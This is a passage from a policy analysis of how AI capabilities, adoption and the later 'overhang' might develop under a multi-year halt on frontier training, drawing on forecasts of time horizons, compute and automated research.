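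The same work connects compute to a more tangible measure, the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research and training compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope linking log compute to log horizon explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its amount of training text. The fit is good, but the check covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

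On the old trend, the length of tasks AI could do doubled every seven months. In the central data-centre case, an AI that could do two-hour tasks at the start of the halt would manage tasks of nearly 4 hours after one year and about 11 hours after five. If the old trend continued for five years without a halt, it would manage tasks of about 760 hours, or 19 working weeks. That gap is probably too wide, because progress could slow even without a halt. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced steady compute growth with OpenAI's spending projections, the projected date for month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033.

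### Which abilities would rise and which would stall

An average over all abilities hides most of what users would notice, as DeepSeek's large gains in mathematics and flat factual recall showed.

| Ability | Data-centre case | Commodity case |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code with automatic checks | Large rise, then slower | Clear rise on chosen tasks |
| Long tasks made of familiar steps | Large rise where each stage can be checked | Moderate, mostly from scaffolds |
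| Work on private records, such as clinical notes | Clear rise | Clear rise for whoever holds the records |
| Judgement without a checker, such as strategy | Small and hard to measure | Small |
| Broad factual knowledge without retrieval | Near plateau | Near plateau |
| Tasks that the model almost never completes | Plateau, with exceptions | Plateau |

Progress on long tasks is the hardest to predict, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps, even if the AI learns no new kind of step. Reinforcement learning is good at improving reliability, so time horizons in software could grow faster than the central estimate while most other abilities lag behind it.

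When a model never completes a task, sampling and reinforcement learning have no successful attempts to build on. During a halt, any solutions to learn from would have to come from other existing models or from people, and long solutions are slow and expensive for people to write.

### Existing models as researchers

The most serious reason to doubt a plateau is that AI systems could take over post-training research. Dario Amodei's November essay describes a spectrum of automation in AI development. At one end, Anthropic has for years used models to make its chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, which he says AI can't yet do. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's founders thinks this could happen as soon as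 2027.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much automation would speed up capability gains. That uncertainty matters more here than how much of the work AI does, because researchers during a halt may have plenty of labour but a fixed number of chips.

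An appendix to the time-horizon paper gives a way to estimate the effect. It replaces experimental compute E in the equation with a mixture of compute and labour L:

E^(1−α) × L^α

Suppose α is 0.3, λ is 1, and AI systems multiply research labour by ten while compute stays the same. Research then goes about twice as fast (10^0.3). With β at 1, efficiency after five years is 13.5 times its starting level instead of 7.3 times. That adds only 0.2 years of normal progress, because faster research also reaches the difficult ideas sooner. With β at 0.2, meaning ideas become harder to find much more slowly, the same doubling of research speed would add about 0.8 years.

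Neither calculation includes feedback, in which each improved model speeds up the search for the next improvement. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that AI able to automate all AI research might speed up software progress perhaps tenfold. It considers several possible bottlenecks, including retraining models from scratch and running expensive experiments, and judges none of them decisive. A halt would ban retraining from scratch, so feedback could work only through post-training, scaffolds and cheaper inference. This makes an explosive rise less likely than it would be without a halt, but the evidence isn't good enough to rule one out in the data-centre case. An explosive rise is very unlikely on home computers, which lack the capacity for the experiments.

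### Better hardware and stronger weights

In the commodity case, a graphics card with more memory could matter more than any training method. A 64 GB card would hold a 4-bit model of about 100 billion parameters, compared with about 40 billion for a 32 GB card, so its owner could run a better model that was trained before the halt. But data centres also need memory to run existing models and would compete with home users for the same chips. If memory stayed scarce, this gain would arrive late or only for people who could afford it.

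The other event is the release of stronger weights. If a developer published its best closed model, open models would catch up with the frontier at once. Organisations with servers would benefit first, because the largest models don't fit on home machines. Home users would benefit mostly through smaller models trained on the released model's answers.

Either event would lift commodity users towards the frontier that existed when the halt began, and neither would move that frontier.

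### Fewer teachers and older knowledge

Trailing developers depend on leading ones more than the gap between their release dates suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The estimate builds on an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a policy research group. American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and Chinese developers make up roughly half of that through distillation. At 15-fold growth a year, a 16-fold gap is also worth about a year, so the 13-month figure is at least consistent with the scale used here.

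Followers have other advantages besides distillation. ChinaTalk points out that they buy training problems and specialised datasets more cheaply a few months after the leaders do, and adopt methods that others have already proved. In a worldwide halt, they could go on doing this until they matched the best existing models. After that they would have nothing better to follow, and improved open models, many of them Chinese, would appear more slowly.

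Even the existing teacher models are becoming harder to distill. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Coding agents' work is harder to hide, because they edit files and run commands on the customer's own machine. Programming skills will therefore probably keep spreading more easily than skills that depend on hidden reasoning.

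A model's knowledge also goes out of date. If a tenth of the facts in a field change each year, a model that had them all right at the start has 81% right after two years and 59% after five. Software libraries, prices, laws and medical guidelines change much more than school algebra does. Retrieval can supply the new facts, and modest continued pretraining in a data centre can add them to the model. But in a field that has changed a lot, a model has to process more text before each task, and it may fail to detect that something it learned in training is out of date. Fixed benchmarks don't measure this decline, so published scores could rise while a model without retrieval becomes less useful.

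### What forecasters expect

The few explicit forecasts mostly concern short delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. If other research continues, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

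He expects more from Amodei's proposed waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. The table gives his median estimates for two milestones.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

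The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

On these figures, delaying pretraining sets progress back by about 5 to 7% of the delay's length. That ratio can't be applied to a five-year halt. During a six-week delay, researchers keep finding improvements and then put them into the postponed run, so they lose little. In a long halt, most pretraining ideas never get used in a model.

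The AI Futures Project has proposed rules that its researchers think a real pause would need. The simplest version requires companies to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers. Even then, people would find ways to run the models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile data for later training. A milder version reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Both versions restrict all research compute, whatever stage of training it serves, so for this group the outcome of a halt depends on whether large-scale reinforcement learning and experiments may continue.

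Caputo gives more reason to expect continued progress. Writing in 2025, he cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, while reasoning methods kept raising capabilities. If pretraining had already stopped helping, halting it would barely slow progress. Later evidence weakens that argument, since OpenAI's perplexity figures show its models getting better at predicting text again after GPT-5.2. Caputo's broader point still holds, because the gains in between came largely from other methods.

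The argument for an early plateau is that each further gain takes more compute than the last. Toby Ord estimates that a full GPT generation's worth of improvement would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, and the time-horizon model also supports an early plateau once compute stops growing. Both describe known methods, however, and a more efficient way to learn from experience would change the result.

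The evidence best fits a mixed outcome. If reinforcement learning on large clusters is still allowed, progress in mathematics and programming could look much like normal for the first year or two, then slow clearly. If it isn't allowed, most users would see few new abilities, but existing ones would become cheaper, more reliable and more widely available.

### Use can grow while models stand still

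Economic effects may not follow the same curve as capabilities. Caputo observed in 2025 that AI models had spread slowly through the economy and had fallen short of expectations in many practical applications. Companies still have to connect models to their records, change procedures, teach staff to use the models and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and they could continue all of this if frontier training stopped.

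Some observers expect that process to have large effects. Semafor's *View* holds that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth if frontier development stopped today, provided companies build more data centres. Rodriguez likewise says today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* makes the narrower claim that wide adoption of current AI could change the nature of work. These are judgements, and Semafor's gives no growth rate to check.

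Wider adoption could matter more than better models for a while, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model saves 30% of the time on tasks that make up a fifth of all work, and a quarter of firms use it, so that it saves 1.5% of working time overall. If three quarters of firms adopt it, the saving triples to 4.5% with the weights unchanged. If, without a halt, better models would have doubled the share of suitable tasks over the same period, the saving would have reached 9%, so half of that saving would be lost to the halt.

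Whether adoption would continue depends on why it has been slow. If the causes are habits and old software, firms can catch up even if the model is frozen. If firms hold back because the models make too many mistakes, adoption will stall unless post-training makes the models more reliable. Both causes probably contribute, to degrees that vary by industry.

Policy could also speed up adoption. IFP proposes that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, governments should encourage companies to move chips and staff to running models, building applications and doing safety work. In the data-centre case, the chips freed from pretraining could serve many more users. In the commodity case, there would be no such spare chips. If the data centres closed, many businesses would lose the models they already use, and economic output could fall before it rose.

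### The jump when training resumes

A halt may also create an overhang, which is potential progress that builds up until training resumes. Suppose the halt lasts two years while factories keep making chips and researchers keep testing ideas on small models. Without the halt, the largest run would have grown 25-fold and efficiency ninefold, a 225-fold increase in effective compute. A developer that could use that full increase in its first new run would gain two years of normal progress in one step.

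AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the likely result somewhere between that outcome and the opposite one, in which progress resumes at its old rate and stays two years behind for good. A jump also requires the rule to end suddenly or developers to evade it. If governments raise the ceiling gradually, they can spread the same progress over several years.

There are good reasons to doubt that developers would catch up completely. Each large run teaches them how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the same company did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, staff and better research tools, and a halt would weaken all of these. If developers were willing to increase compute only tenfold per run, and each run took six months, they would need two runs, or one year, to close the 25-fold gap in compute.

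History offers little support for large jumps either. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for technologies that leapt ahead after a pause, and its short answer is that there are none. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, one participant names land speed records as a partial exception, but the burst didn't last and few people were trying to break them. None of these technologies had an ingredient quite like training compute, which a company can multiply by using more chips, so the lack of precedents is only weak evidence against large jumps.

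People also disagree about how many chips would pile up. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that hardware advances partly because frontier developers demand it, so a pause would slow hardware too. A critic replies there that Nvidia grew by selling graphics cards for video games, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. The second point is persuasive if the data centres stay open, because companies would have good reason to buy more chips to serve their customers, but much less so if an agreement shuts them.

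Another objection is that racing ahead doesn't remove the surplus. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* points out that when a large training run ends, its chips become free to run many copies of the new model. But a long halt could still make the surplus much larger.

The danger is greatest if an international agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project warns that large amounts of compute kept away from capabilities research could then produce very rapid progress. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the drastic remedy in the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each country's rival could easily seize them. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its chips so that the other could not take them. The plan works only if both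 governments believe the chips would be destroyed and then carry out the destruction. If the plan failed, the new data centres would speed up the race.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period might not lengthen that period and could even shorten it. He prefers limits that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more.

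The kind of halt that allows the most progress while it lasts would also lead to the largest jump in capabilities once it ends. Five years of work in data centres would leave developers with large collections of problems, checkers and reinforcement learning recipes, all of which they could apply to the first new base model.
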